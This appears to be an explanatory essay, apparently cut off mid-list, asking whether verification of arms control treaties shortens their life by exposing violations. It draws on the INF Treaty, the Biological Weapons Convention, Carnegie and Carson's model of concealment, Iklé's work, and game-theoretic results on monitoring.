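# Does verification shorten the life of treaties by exposing violations?

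## What does it mean for a treaty to be verified, violated and durable?

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and many provide for verification, meaning some way for the parties to check on each other. Two well-known treaties seem to run against diplomats' usual expectation that verification strengthens a treaty. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each side watched the other do it. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States declared that Russia had broken it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and is still in force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 189 parties to it and no uses of its withdrawal article. It has survived even though doubts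 about Soviet compliance later proved justified, as the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2016) notes.

One reading of the pair is that verification shortened the INF Treaty's life by exposing cheating. Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as verification, a violation and the end of a treaty, and arguments about these cases often use each term in several senses.

### Kinds of verification

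*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. Ifft, in a paper on deep nuclear reductions, calls the collection of information "monitoring" and uses "verification" only for the judgement about compliance that governments make at the political level. Two governments can reach different judgements from the same satellite photograph.

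Treaties differ mainly in who may monitor compliance and from where. Some, like the Biological Weapons Convention, provide for no monitoring. Others, like the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used without entering the other side's territory. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could watch for explosions from a distance.

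An on-site inspection is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors, under rights that the agreement gives them. Under the INF Treaty, the parties inspected each other. Article XI allowed each side 20 short-notice visits a year to the other's missile sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then ten a year for five more (Reagan Library, 1987). Each side could also keep a permanent watch on the gates of one missile plant, the United States at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviet Union at Magna in Utah. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check what states without nuclear weapons have declared about their nuclear material, and it leaves seals and cameras in place.

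These categories describe the rights in a treaty's text, not what governments know. SIPRI's *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that evidence of a possible violation rarely comes only from the devices set up to verify the treaty. Intelligence agencies also monitor compliance with unverified treaties. A treaty can also rely on another treaty's verification measures. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 had no explicit verification provisions, but Mayhew and colleagues report an understanding that it would use the measures available under an earlier treaty, START I.

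Verification can also change during a treaty's life. The INF Treaty had unlimited duration, but its inspection rights ran for only 13 years, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates the last inspections to 2001. For the remaining 18 years the parties had national technical means, a ban on hiding things from those means, and a joint commission for compliance questions. Describing it as a treaty with inspectors is therefore misleading for the period in which it collapsed.

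### Violation, detection, exposure and finding

A violation is an act that breaks the agreement, whether or not anyone else knows about it. Detection occurs when another party or a monitoring body obtains evidence of the act and recognises the act as a violation. Exposure occurs when a violation known to one party or monitor becomes known to the others or to the public. A formal finding is an official declaration by a state or an international body, based on stated evidence, that a breach took place. A violation can be called documented only after such a finding.

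Each of these can happen without leading to the next. Iraq, for example, violated the NPT for years by running a secret nuclear weapons programme while under IAEA inspection. The inspectors had concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, and the programme came to light only in 1991.

A government that detects a possible violation must decide whether to expose it. SIPRI divides the process into stages: monitoring, processing the data, analysing it, identifying an event as a violation, evaluating how much it matters, and responding. Political judgement plays a larger part at each stage. When evaluating a violation, officials often agree on what the evidence is but disagree about what it means. The government may then make a public accusation, quietly ask for an explanation, or say nothing, perhaps to protect an intelligence source. If a treaty has only two parties, the other party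 already knows about the violation once it has detected it, so exposure means telling the public, or at least people at home who didn't know, such as a legislature that has never seen the president's evidence.

Violations can also come to light without monitoring. Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no monitors.

A formal finding can be wrong. False alarms, which are signals of cheating when none took place, become more common as monitoring becomes more sensitive. Designers can reduce them by raising the threshold at which a signal counts, but then they miss more real violations. For example, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) of 1979 forbade certain missile modifications that changed throw-weight (the load a missile can carry) by more than 5 per cent. According to SIPRI, existing techniques might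 detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. A government that announced a violation on such evidence could easily be mistaken.

The opening contrast also depends on what counts as a documented violation. The United States has formally accused Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia has accused the United States. The most recent US accusation Finke cites is in the 2025 US compliance report. Official accusations have therefore been made under both this convention and the INF Treaty, but no state has left the Biological Weapons Convention over them.

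### How treaties end, and how they go on without compliance

"The treaty ended" can describe several legal situations, and a treaty can stop working without any of them.

| What happens | Legal position afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One party withdraws | The remaining parties still owe each other performance | North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003; many parties don't recognise it |
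| The treaty ends for everyone | No party owes further performance | One signatory's notice could end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 for all; Japan gave it |
| A party suspends its participation | The treaty continues to exist while performance stops | Russia and New START, 2023 |
| The treaty expires | Obligations cease on a date fixed in advance | New START, 2026 |
| The treaty stays in force unkept | All obligations continue on paper | By September 2025, 57 of 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had filed climate plans due that February |

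Formal survival means that an agreement is still legally in force, whether or not the parties keep it. The compliance rate is the share of parties that keep its main obligations, or the share of years in which they do. The last row of the table shows survival with poor compliance. Parties can also comply with an agreement that is not in force. The United States never ratified SALT II, but according to Mayhew and colleagues, each side agreed to abide by its terms as long as the other did, an arrangement that broke down in the mid-1980s. A record of treaties in force would omit those years of restraint.

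Exit covers both withdrawal and declared suspension, since in each case a government announces that it will stop performing its obligations. Expiry is a separate category because the negotiators set the date at the start, so reaching it shows little about whether the parties fell out. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, alleging American non-compliance, and the treaty later expired. Counting only the expiry would wrongly suggest that New START ran its full term without disruption.

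### The legal routes out

Governments most often leave an arms control treaty by using its withdrawal clause. Article XV of the INF Treaty, a typical example, let either party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and state what those events were. The withdrawing government judges its own supreme interests, and the other side need not have done anything wrong. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush publicly cited the threat of missile attack by terrorists or rogue states and the changed world after the Soviet collapse.

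New START and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice of withdrawal, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve. Finke places a four-month period at the 28th percentile in a dataset of 86 international agreements, so most of them give the other parties longer to react.

A breach by another party opens a second route. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose official English text the British foreign ministry publishes (FCDO (1980)). Article 60 concerns material breach, which means either repudiating a treaty without legal justification or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Minor or technical breaches don't qualify. The consequences depend on how many parties there are:

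- In a two-party treaty, a material breach by one side entitles the other to invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty, or for suspending all or part of it.
- In a treaty with more parties, the others can terminate or suspend it because of the breach only by unanimous agreement, either towards the violator alone or for everyone. A party that the breach specially affects may invoke it to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other innocent party may suspend its own performance only if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes everybody's position. Disarmament treaties would seem to fit that description, since each party gives up weapons on the understanding that the rest do too.

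The INF Treaty was in practice an agreement between two powers, while the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties. Under these rules, a breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party end it, but ending the Convention for everyone would take the consent of nearly every state in the world. Withdrawals wouldn't automatically end it either, because under Article 55 a multilateral treaty doesn't terminate merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. The number of parties, rather than verification, could therefore explain part of the difference in the two treaties' formal survival.

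Invoking Article 60 takes longer than it might appear. Under Article 65, the complaining state must notify the other parties of its claim, its reasons and what it proposes to do, and must normally wait at least three months for objections. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. Quietly tolerating a known breach is also legally risky, because under Article 45 a state that behaves as though the treaty were still sound can lose the right to invoke that breach. It would still keep any right to leave under a withdrawal clause.

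Governments can combine suspension with withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports that the United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal on the same day, 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its participation that day too, and the treaty lapsed six months later.

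Both the INF clause and Article 60 require the departing state to give reasons, and a documented violation is an easy one to give. A government that wants to leave because the treaty no longer suits it has an incentive to cite the other side's cheating if it can. So even when an exit follows a documented violation, the violation may not have caused it.

### Two chains from verification to durability

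The claim that verification shortens treaties has three steps: verification makes the parties more likely to detect a violation, detection leads to exposure, and exposure leads to exit. The first step is fairly secure, though its strength depends on how much the parties will pay and how much intrusion they will accept. The second depends on a political choice, and many treaties set up confidential commissions so that governments can settle a question before it becomes public. In the third step, the law permits exit but never requires it. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and the NPT remained in force.

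In the rival chain, the same capacity to detect violations also prevents some of them, because a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. That leaves fewer violations to expose. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that this works even when monitoring is far from perfect, because a would-be violator can't know whether, or how soon, others will notice. Several overlapping sources of information increase that uncertainty. Verification also lets honest parties show that they are complying, which removes suspicions that might otherwise have led a party to withdraw. They acknowledge in their handbook that deterrence fails against a state that doesn't care about being caught, and that a cheat can sometimes use a clean inspection report as cover.

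Both chains can be true at once, and a small calculation shows how they trade off. Let $v$ be the probability that a party commits a violation over some period, $d$ the probability that others detect it, $e$ the probability that detection leads to exposure, and $x$ the probability that exposure leads to exit. Then

$$P(\text{exit through exposure}) = v \times d \times e \times x$$

Verification raises $d$ and, if deterrence works, lowers $v$. In an invented example with $e$ and $x$ fixed, a treaty without verification has a 40 per cent chance of being violated, and a violation has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, so the chance of a detected violation is 8 per cent. If verification raises detection to 80 per cent and halves violations to 20 per cent, the chance of a detected violation doubles to 16 per cent. The treaty is then more likely to end through exposure, even though the parties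 comply with it more. If violations fall to 5 per cent, the chance of a detected violation drops to 4 per cent, and both survival and compliance improve. Because detection is four times as likely with verification, violations have to fall to a quarter of their former level, or 10 per cent, to keep the risk of exit through exposure from rising.

The formula leaves out exits unrelated to a proven violation, such as the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and exits over suspicions that nobody could confirm or dispel. Reassurance mainly reduces exits of the second kind. The formula also holds $e$ and $x$ constant, though verification might well change them. Inspectors' evidence may be easier to publish than a secret intercept, and a joint commission may make a quiet settlement more likely.

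The two chains also leave different amounts of evidence. When a state withdraws after a violation is exposed, the public record contains an accusation and a dated notice of withdrawal. If a government considers a violation but abandons it for fear of inspectors, there is usually no public record. A list of famous treaty failures will therefore contain many possible examples of the first chain and almost none of the second, regardless of which is stronger.

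## Why might exposing a violation end an agreement?

Treaty law lets governments choose whether to leave an agreement over a breach, so the claim that exposure ends agreements has to explain why they would choose to leave. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that publicizing violations can hurt cooperation under some conditions, and that governments who understand this sometimes keep other countries' violations secret. They accept that publicity often helps, as most scholars of international institutions had assumed, because it lets other states punish cheats and lets honest states trust that they would hear of any defection.

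### Pessimism and threat

Carnegie and Carson take one of their two mechanisms, which they call pessimism, from sociology. People obey many rules partly because they believe that nearly everyone else does and that breaking them would therefore bring disgrace. In research on tax compliance and juvenile gangs, people underestimated how common violations were when the violations were hard to see, so they felt more pressure to comply. Carnegie and Carson think that governments behave similarly, and that a government that discovers others cheating concludes that cheating would hurt its own reputation less than it had supposed. This can happen even if the violator is neither a neighbour nor an enemy.

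The effect of exposing a violation depends on what governments believed beforehand. If they already assume that cheating is common, another case changes little. A new norm that few states have adopted is more fragile than an old one.

The other mechanism, threat, does depend on who the violator is. A government that learns of a rival's secret weapons programme may start its own in self-defence, even if it thinks almost every other state is honest. Each such reaction can alarm another state in turn. This can happen only where one state's breach endangers another, as in arms control or a ceasefire. Exposing human rights violations shouldn't set off this kind of reaction, because they usually pose little danger to other states.

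In both mechanisms, the exposed violation leads to another violation, which isn't the same as withdrawal. The reacting government might give notice and leave, but it might also arm in secret while remaining a party, which would lower the compliance rate without formally ending the treaty. Carnegie and Carson don't model withdrawal, so their theory explains more directly how exposure could weaken compliance with an agreement than how it could end one.

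### The enforcer's choice

Carnegie and Carson model the argument as a game among three states: a potential violator, an enforcer with good intelligence, and a third state that depends on the enforcer for information.

1. Chance sets how much the potential violator would gain from breaking the rule. The gain is small with probability $p$ and large otherwise. The third state knows only the odds.
2. The potential violator keeps or breaks the rule. The enforcer sees which, and the third state doesn't.
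3. If there is a violation, chance sets how severely the enforcer can punish it. The punishment available is heavy with probability $q$.
4. The enforcer either publishes its evidence or hides the violation at a small cost. It can't invent a violation that didn't happen.
5. If the enforcer publishes, the violator either backs down and escapes punishment, or carries on and accepts it.
6. The third state, knowing whatever it has been able to learn, keeps or breaks the rule itself.

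The third state's decision drives the result. Let $b$ be its net benefit from having the weapon, $d$ the extra security it gets from being armed when the violator is armed too, and $\Omega$ the value it places on each state that keeps the rule, itself included. If the violator is in fact compliant, the third state gets $2\Omega$ by complying and $\Omega + b$ by arming. If the violator is armed, it gets $\Omega$ by complying and $b + d$ by arming. It will therefore copy the violator whenever

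$$b < \Omega < b + d$$

Outside that range the third state does the same thing whatever it learns, so the enforcer has no reason to hide anything. Inside the range, publication of a violation that continues makes the third state arm. Silence leaves it guessing. If it puts the probability of a hidden violation at $r$, it complies as long as

$$r < \frac{\Omega - b}{d}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\Omega$ is 5, $b$ is 2 and $d$ is 6. The third state then keeps complying if it puts the chance of a hidden violation below 50 per cent. Suppose too that the potential violator would comply if its gain were small, and that heavy punishment would always make it back down. If the third state hears nothing, either the potential violator complied, with probability $p$, or it cheated and the enforcer was too weak to stop it, with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.5, those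 probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, so the third state should put the chance of a hidden violation at $0.2/0.8$, or 25 per cent. It keeps complying, although it would have armed if it had known of a violation.

The enforcer wants both other states to comply and prefers one violator to two. It exposes a violation if doing so would make the violator back down. It also exposes a violation if the violator would carry on but the third state wouldn't react, since hiding it would have a drawback and no benefit. The enforcer hides a violation only when it can't reverse the violation and exposure would lead the third state to violate too.

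Two features of Carnegie and Carson's model limit what it can show. First, hiding a violation works only if the third state is uncertain. In a version where everyone knows how much the violator wants the weapon and how hard the enforcer can punish, the third state works out what happened from the enforcer's silence, and concealment fails. Second, Carnegie and Carson assume that each complying state is worth the same to the third state however many others comply. They acknowledge that this removes any effect of the rate of cheating on a state's willingness to comply. The formal result therefore comes from threat alone, and the case for pessimism rests on their verbal argument and the historical record.

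### Thirteen nuclear programmes

To test their theory, Carnegie and Carson asked whether the United States had behaved like the enforcer in their model. They looked at states that secretly pursued nuclear weapons after the norm against new arsenals formed in the late 1960s, and that hadn't yet announced a weapon or openly tested one. They left out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents remain classified, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other governments did. That left 13 programmes in 12 states, because they counted Iraq separately before and after 1990.

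For each programme, they used declassified intelligence and policy papers, along with histories, to judge whether American officials expected the state to back down under pressure. They then judged how likely officials thought other states were to follow, taking into account regional rivalries and how well established the non-proliferation regime was at the time. Finally, they recorded what the US government did with its information.

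| | Officials expected the state to back down | Officials did not expect it to back down |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Argentina, Brazil: publicised |
| High risk that others would follow | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan: publicised | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa: concealed |

All 13 match the prediction. As in the concealed cases, American officials feared that a South Korean bomb would provoke North Korea and Japan. But Seoul depended on American trade, loans and military protection, and in 1975 officials thought early, firm pressure would work. They alerted countries that might supply nuclear equipment and leaked the story to the press. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976. In Brazil's case, American officials doubted they could stop the programme, but they didn't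 expect Argentina to respond with a bomb of its own, and they made no attempt to hide the programme.

Carnegie and Carson count a programme as "publicised" if Washington shared its private information about it with other governments or international bodies, made an official statement or authorised a leak. Some of the exposures they count were therefore much less public than a formal finding that a state had broken a treaty.

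### Israel in 1969

The article's best-documented case of concealment is Israel. American analysts predicted in 1961 that Israel would have a nuclear weapon by 1966 or 1967, and by 1969 officials had concluded that it had one. The NPT had opened for signature the year before and wasn't yet in force. Washington had threatened to reduce its support for Israel and had offered security guarantees and aid, but neither had worked. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought that no Israeli prime minister could survive politically after giving up such an advantage, and that the United States could not force one to.

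Officials then considered how other countries would react if they learned of Israel's nuclear capability. Joseph Sisco wrote to the Secretary of State in April 1969 that the Arab states might seek Soviet nuclear protection until they could build their own weapons. This is an almost pure example of the threat mechanism. Other officials worried about countries that Israel didn't endanger. Henry Owen, of the State Department's policy planning staff, warned that if the capability became known, states able to build nuclear weapons would be more likely to do so and less likely to sign the NPT.

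In July Kissinger told Nixon, in a memo that Carnegie and Carson quote, that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". He argued that, since the United States couldn't control the programme, the only objective it might achieve was persuading Israel to keep it secret. Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, visited Washington that September. According to the historians whom Carnegie and Carson follow, Israel agreed not to test or declare a weapon, and Nixon probably promised in return not to press Israel to dismantle the programme or join the NPT.

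The secret lasted less than a year. In July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that Washington assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. Carnegie and Carson found no sign that anyone in the administration had authorised the leak. Officials had expected some leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain that other governments could avoid reacting.

The leak provides a rough test of their fears. The newspaper reported that American officials were particularly worried about India, Japan and Sweden. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Carnegie and Carson trace its programme to its rivalry with China and to domestic politics. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976. These outcomes are weak evidence against the officials' forecast, because the officials most feared an acknowledged arsenal, and neither government had acknowledged one.

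### How far the nuclear cases reach

Of the five states whose programmes Washington concealed, only Iraq was a party to the NPT at the time. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined, and South Africa joined in 1991, after it had begun to dismantle its weapons. Carnegie and Carson include non-members because they are studying a norm that governments applied to everyone. But four of the five concealments hid no breach of the treaty, which matters for the question of how long treaties last. The NPT survived the exposure of Iraq's breach in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war, so its neighbours learned of the danger after it had receded.

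Other motives could also explain some of the concealment. Carnegie and Carson themselves call the Pakistan case overdetermined, meaning that it had several sufficient causes. Pakistan was central to American policy in Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of December 1979, and publicity would have triggered aid cuts by Congress. They reply that the United States had settled on concealment before the invasion. Yet they also report that the United States did not try to hide Pakistan's programme before 1980, and that it shared intelligence with France to stop the sale of a nuclear plant. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the case adds little support to the theory.

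Loyalty to allies doesn't explain the whole pattern, since neither India nor Iraq was an American ally. A wish to avoid looking powerless doesn't explain it well either, because the United States publicised the Argentine and Brazilian programmes even though it doubted it could stop them.

The division into "concealed" and "publicised" simplifies some complicated cases. India's 1974 explosion was public, but American officials kept to themselves their belief that India would go on to make weapons. In 1977 the United States and three European governments threatened to break off relations with South Africa if it tested a device. The US government publicly took credit when the test didn't go ahead, but later turned to concealment.

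A larger limitation is that these documents show officials' fears but can't establish that exposure would have led other states to arm, let alone that it would have ended the NPT. Officials kept quiet when they were most afraid, so there is little record of what publicity would have done in those cases. Because they had usually judged it safe to publicize the violations they did expose, a historian who counted exposures and found that few led other states to arm could underestimate the risk. In the earlier formula for exit through exposure, the chance that a detected violation becomes public ($e$) may be lowest where publicity would do the most damage ($x$), so estimating the two separately and multiplying them would be a mistake.

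The evidence about these programmes also came mostly from national intelligence. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors had never carried out a special inspection of a suspect site. The 13 programmes therefore test a theory about exposure but provide little direct evidence about verification.

Verification matters to the theory mainly because it can take away the enforcer's choice of whether to disclose a violation. In a variant of the model, Carnegie and Carson replace the enforcer with a monitor that must report every violation. A third state that hears of no violations can then infer that there were none and safely comply. But the monitor also reports violations that nobody can reverse, including those that provoke others to arm. The strongest theoretical reason to think that independent inspection could shorten an agreement's life is that inspectors would have to publish findings that a cautious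 government would have suppressed.

Carnegie and Carson also argue that hiding violations can encourage proliferation. If states know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may arm against a violation that never took place. The problem grows with repetition. As a third state gets information from other sources, it becomes surer that the violator is armed, until the enforcer's silence no longer keeps it from arming too and the enforcer has to start reporting. Carnegie and Carson conclude that a discreet enforcer may prevent more proliferation in the short run, but that a monitor obliged to report does better in the long run. They also think it plausible that the IAEA gained stronger powers after 1991 partly because governments had learned how much Washington had hidden about Iraq.

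### A finding demands a response

Exposure can strain an agreement even when no third state reacts, because the government that found the violation must decide how to respond. In the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961), using a proposed nuclear test ban as his main example.

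Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. He expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He thought that economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might not want to put its other long-term policies at risk. Military measures could be "restorative", returning the injured side to the position it would have held without the agreement. But a cheat who faces only restoration risks little, because it ends up where it would have been anyway if it is caught and gains an advantage if it isn't. Iklé therefore favoured punitive measures that went further, though he warned that they required two sacrifices, higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

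Iklé's argument about deterrence also bears on how long agreements last. Restoring the military position usually means doing what the agreement forbids, and punitive rearmament means doing more of it, so a government that responds as Iklé recommended will often have to suspend the agreement or leave it. Before the violation was exposed, the government could have tolerated it without appearing to. Afterward, everyone can see if it does nothing. The violator and the other parties then learn that cheating has few consequences, which feeds the pessimism that Carnegie and Carson describe.

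Governments sometimes avoid choosing how to respond to a violation by not officially finding one. The Reagan administration kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device long after it knew otherwise, because admitting the truth would have triggered aid cuts. Congress had made the cuts automatic to try to prevent inaction, but this gave the administration a reason not to report what it knew.

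Writing four decades after Iklé, Roberts found the choice less stark. Treaties now had consultative commissions and review conferences, and governments could take a case to the UN Security Council or impose sanctions while keeping the treaty. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said sanctions were instrumental in getting Pyongyang to make the decisions Washington wanted. Roberts also counted more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined after 1961, even though other parties, above all the Soviet Union, had violated agreements in every decade. Repeated exposure of violations evidently didn't persuade successive presidents that such agreements were worthless.

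The parties to a large treaty also face unequal pressure to respond, because a breach may endanger only a few of them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian members showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. Governments can also dispute the evidence. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia (the "Yellow Rain" allegations), but failed to convince many friendly governments. Roberts suspects that some states find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in punishing anyone. A finding by one government may therefore force a decision on that government and hardly anyone else, though in a two-party treaty that could be enough to end the agreement.

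### Violations in domestic politics

Each government and legislature usually includes people who opposed the agreement before anyone broke it. Some object to its terms and others to arms control in general. A violation gives them an argument that can win over colleagues who never shared their original objection. In 1983 Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who sat on the intelligence committee and had advised on the SALT negotiations, complained that the debate about Soviet violations had sunk into technical and legal trivia. He saw the violations as symptoms of a larger problem, which was America's military position after two decades of arms control. Someone who accepts that argument won't be satisfied if the Soviet Union corrects a particular breach.

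Voters cannot easily judge such claims. *Politics of verification*, a Reagan-era article in the *World Policy Journal*, describes how both sides exaggerated. Supporters of arms control said that satellites could read Soviet licence plates and that cheating was virtually impossible, while opponents compiled long lists of alleged violations. Nearly all the relevant information was secret, so the public could not check either side's claims, and politicians could use the issue to strengthen or weaken confidence in an agreement as it suited them.

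Opponents can do the same without any evidence of cheating, by saying that nobody could detect it. Allan Krass gives examples in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of SIPRI's Cold War study. The Reagan administration said that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable. One analysis that Krass cites concluded that many of the officials involved opposed any such ban, and other analysts had made a strong case that monitoring would work. Earlier, Nixon had instructed Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator at the first strategic arms talks, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept. Krass still thinks that most arms control proposals raise genuine worries about verification.

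In *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), Nancy Gallagher argues that some supporters of arms control inadvertently help the unilateralists who want to block any agreement, because they assume that only terms other countries can't accept will win enough support in the United States. A violation could have a similar effect if supporters tried to save the treaty by demanding much stricter terms and the other side refused them.

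Domestic opponents can attack an agreement without verification by complaining that nobody is checking compliance. Verification changes the evidence available to them. An official finding of a violation is more persuasive than a suspicion, particularly when the public can read the inspectors' evidence, and it may win over undecided legislators whose support had kept the agreement in force. Inspectors who find nothing can also embarrass an accuser. To tell whether a finding changed a government's mind or merely gave it an excuse to leave, one has to know which officials wanted to leave before the finding.

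## Why might monitoring make an agreement last longer?

Monitoring might also make an agreement last longer by deterring governments that are tempted to cheat and reassuring those that comply. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, describes both as functions of verification.

### Deterrence

Even a modest chance of detection can deter cheating if being caught is costly enough. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through an example in which two rival powers agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts the race. If the chance of timely discovery is $p$, a secret advance is worth on average

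$$3.2(1-p) + 1.0p = 3.2 - 2.2p$$

This falls to 2.5 when $p$ is about 0.32, so monitoring that misses two violations in three can still remove the incentive to cheat.

Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and the result depends on the other country restarting. It would have a reason to, since waiting while its rival advanced would give it a payoff of 0.6 instead of 1.0. The result also depends on governments making this kind of calculation. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. More monitoring would catch it more often, but the parties have to pay for monitoring, and in this example they would refuse the agreement from the start if monitoring cost twice as much.

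There is little evidence that monitoring deters violations in practice. Chayes suggests that the presence of UN inspectors in Iraq until 1998 contributed to Saddam Hussein's decision to get rid of his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. But Iraq was also under sanctions after losing a war, so it's hard to say how much the inspectors contributed. Chayes also finds few violations of the Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow, but she thinks the two nuclear arsenals did far more than verification to deter either side.

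### Reassurance

Monitoring might make an agreement last longer by reducing false suspicions of cheating. A year without an alarm is reassuring only if the monitors had a good chance of detecting a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other side is cheating. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm in half the years in which someone cheats and in 1 per cent of the years in which nobody does. By Bayes' rule, one year without an alarm lowers the government's estimate to 54 per cent, a second to 37 per cent and a third to 23 per cent. If the inspectors would raise an alarm in only 1 per cent of cheating years and half a per cent of honest ones, three years without an alarm leave the estimate at almost 70 per cent. Without effective monitoring, a false suspicion can last as long as the treaty does, and a government may eventually leave because of it.

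Honest parties sometimes take extra steps to provide evidence of their compliance. Chayes describes how the superpowers opened the roofs of their missile silos as satellites passed over, so the other side could see that the declared missiles were still there.

Reassurance works only if the worried government believes the evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, UN inspectors had a more accurate picture of Iraq's weapons than American intelligence did, and the United States invaded anyway. Chayes adds that handing verification to an international organisation created new distrust, because governments began to question the organisation's objectivity and competence. Reassurance is also harder for some weapons, such as biological ones, where inspections would have to be more intrusive than they were in the Cold War and would still provide less confidence.

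### Kandori's result

No court or police force makes governments keep an arms control agreement. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asks what can sustain one without an outside enforcer when detection is unreliable. Economists study the general problem with repeated games, in which the same players choose many times whether to cooperate. Each player cooperates because of how the others would later respond if it didn't. When monitoring is imperfect, the players see only a signal of each other's choices, which is sometimes wrong.

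Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that the set of payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium, meaning that none of them gains by changing its own plan, expands when the signal becomes more informative. He used the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to it would reproduce the other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why. Players who get a better signal can agree to respond to a deliberately blurred version of it, so they can still do everything they did before.

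This argument requires every player to see the same signal and to base its behaviour only on what everyone has seen. If a player has better private information, nobody can make it act on a less precise version. The game must also stay the same from round to round. Kim and Obara (2023), in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, point out that when circumstances change over time, better monitoring can shrink the set of payoffs available to players with a given degree of patience. They prove that a version of the result still holds in the limit, as players come to value the future almost as much as the present. Governments in an arms control treaty face changing circumstances and are seldom that patient, so the theorem supports a presumption in favour of monitoring that could fail in a particular case.

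### When better information makes cooperation harder

*Less is More* (Kandori and Obara 2003; published in the *International Journal of Game Theory* in 2006) gives a counterexample to the idea that better monitoring always helps players cooperate. It uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. As the public signal became less sensitive to the players' hidden actions, the payoffs they could sustain rose and approached the best possible outcome.

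This can't happen if players respond only to public signals. It requires what *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (2006) calls private strategies, in which a player's behaviour also depends on its own past actions. If an inspectorate announces only that someone has cheated, a government that knows it complied can conclude that the other side cheated, while a government that cheated learns much less. A treaty could exploit the paradox only if governments planned their responses around secret knowledge of their own conduct. Negotiators can hardly write that into a treaty, so the counterexample is a weak argument for monitoring treaties less.

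Sugaya and Wolitzky's exception matters more in practice. They started from a puzzle about price-fixing cartels. Cartels need to detect cheating as much as treaty members do, yet several went to some trouble to hide their members' sales from one another. In a graphite cartel, the firms passed round a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so they could see only the total.

Information about other members makes cheating easier to detect and can help the cartel adapt its prices to the market. But it also shows each member when and where cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky isolate this last effect in a cartel whose members divide up the world and stay out of one another's home markets. Their main theorem needs three substantive assumptions, besides a technical one about how the signals are built:

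- A firm always notices when a rival sells in its home market.
- It can set the best price at home without knowing about conditions elsewhere.
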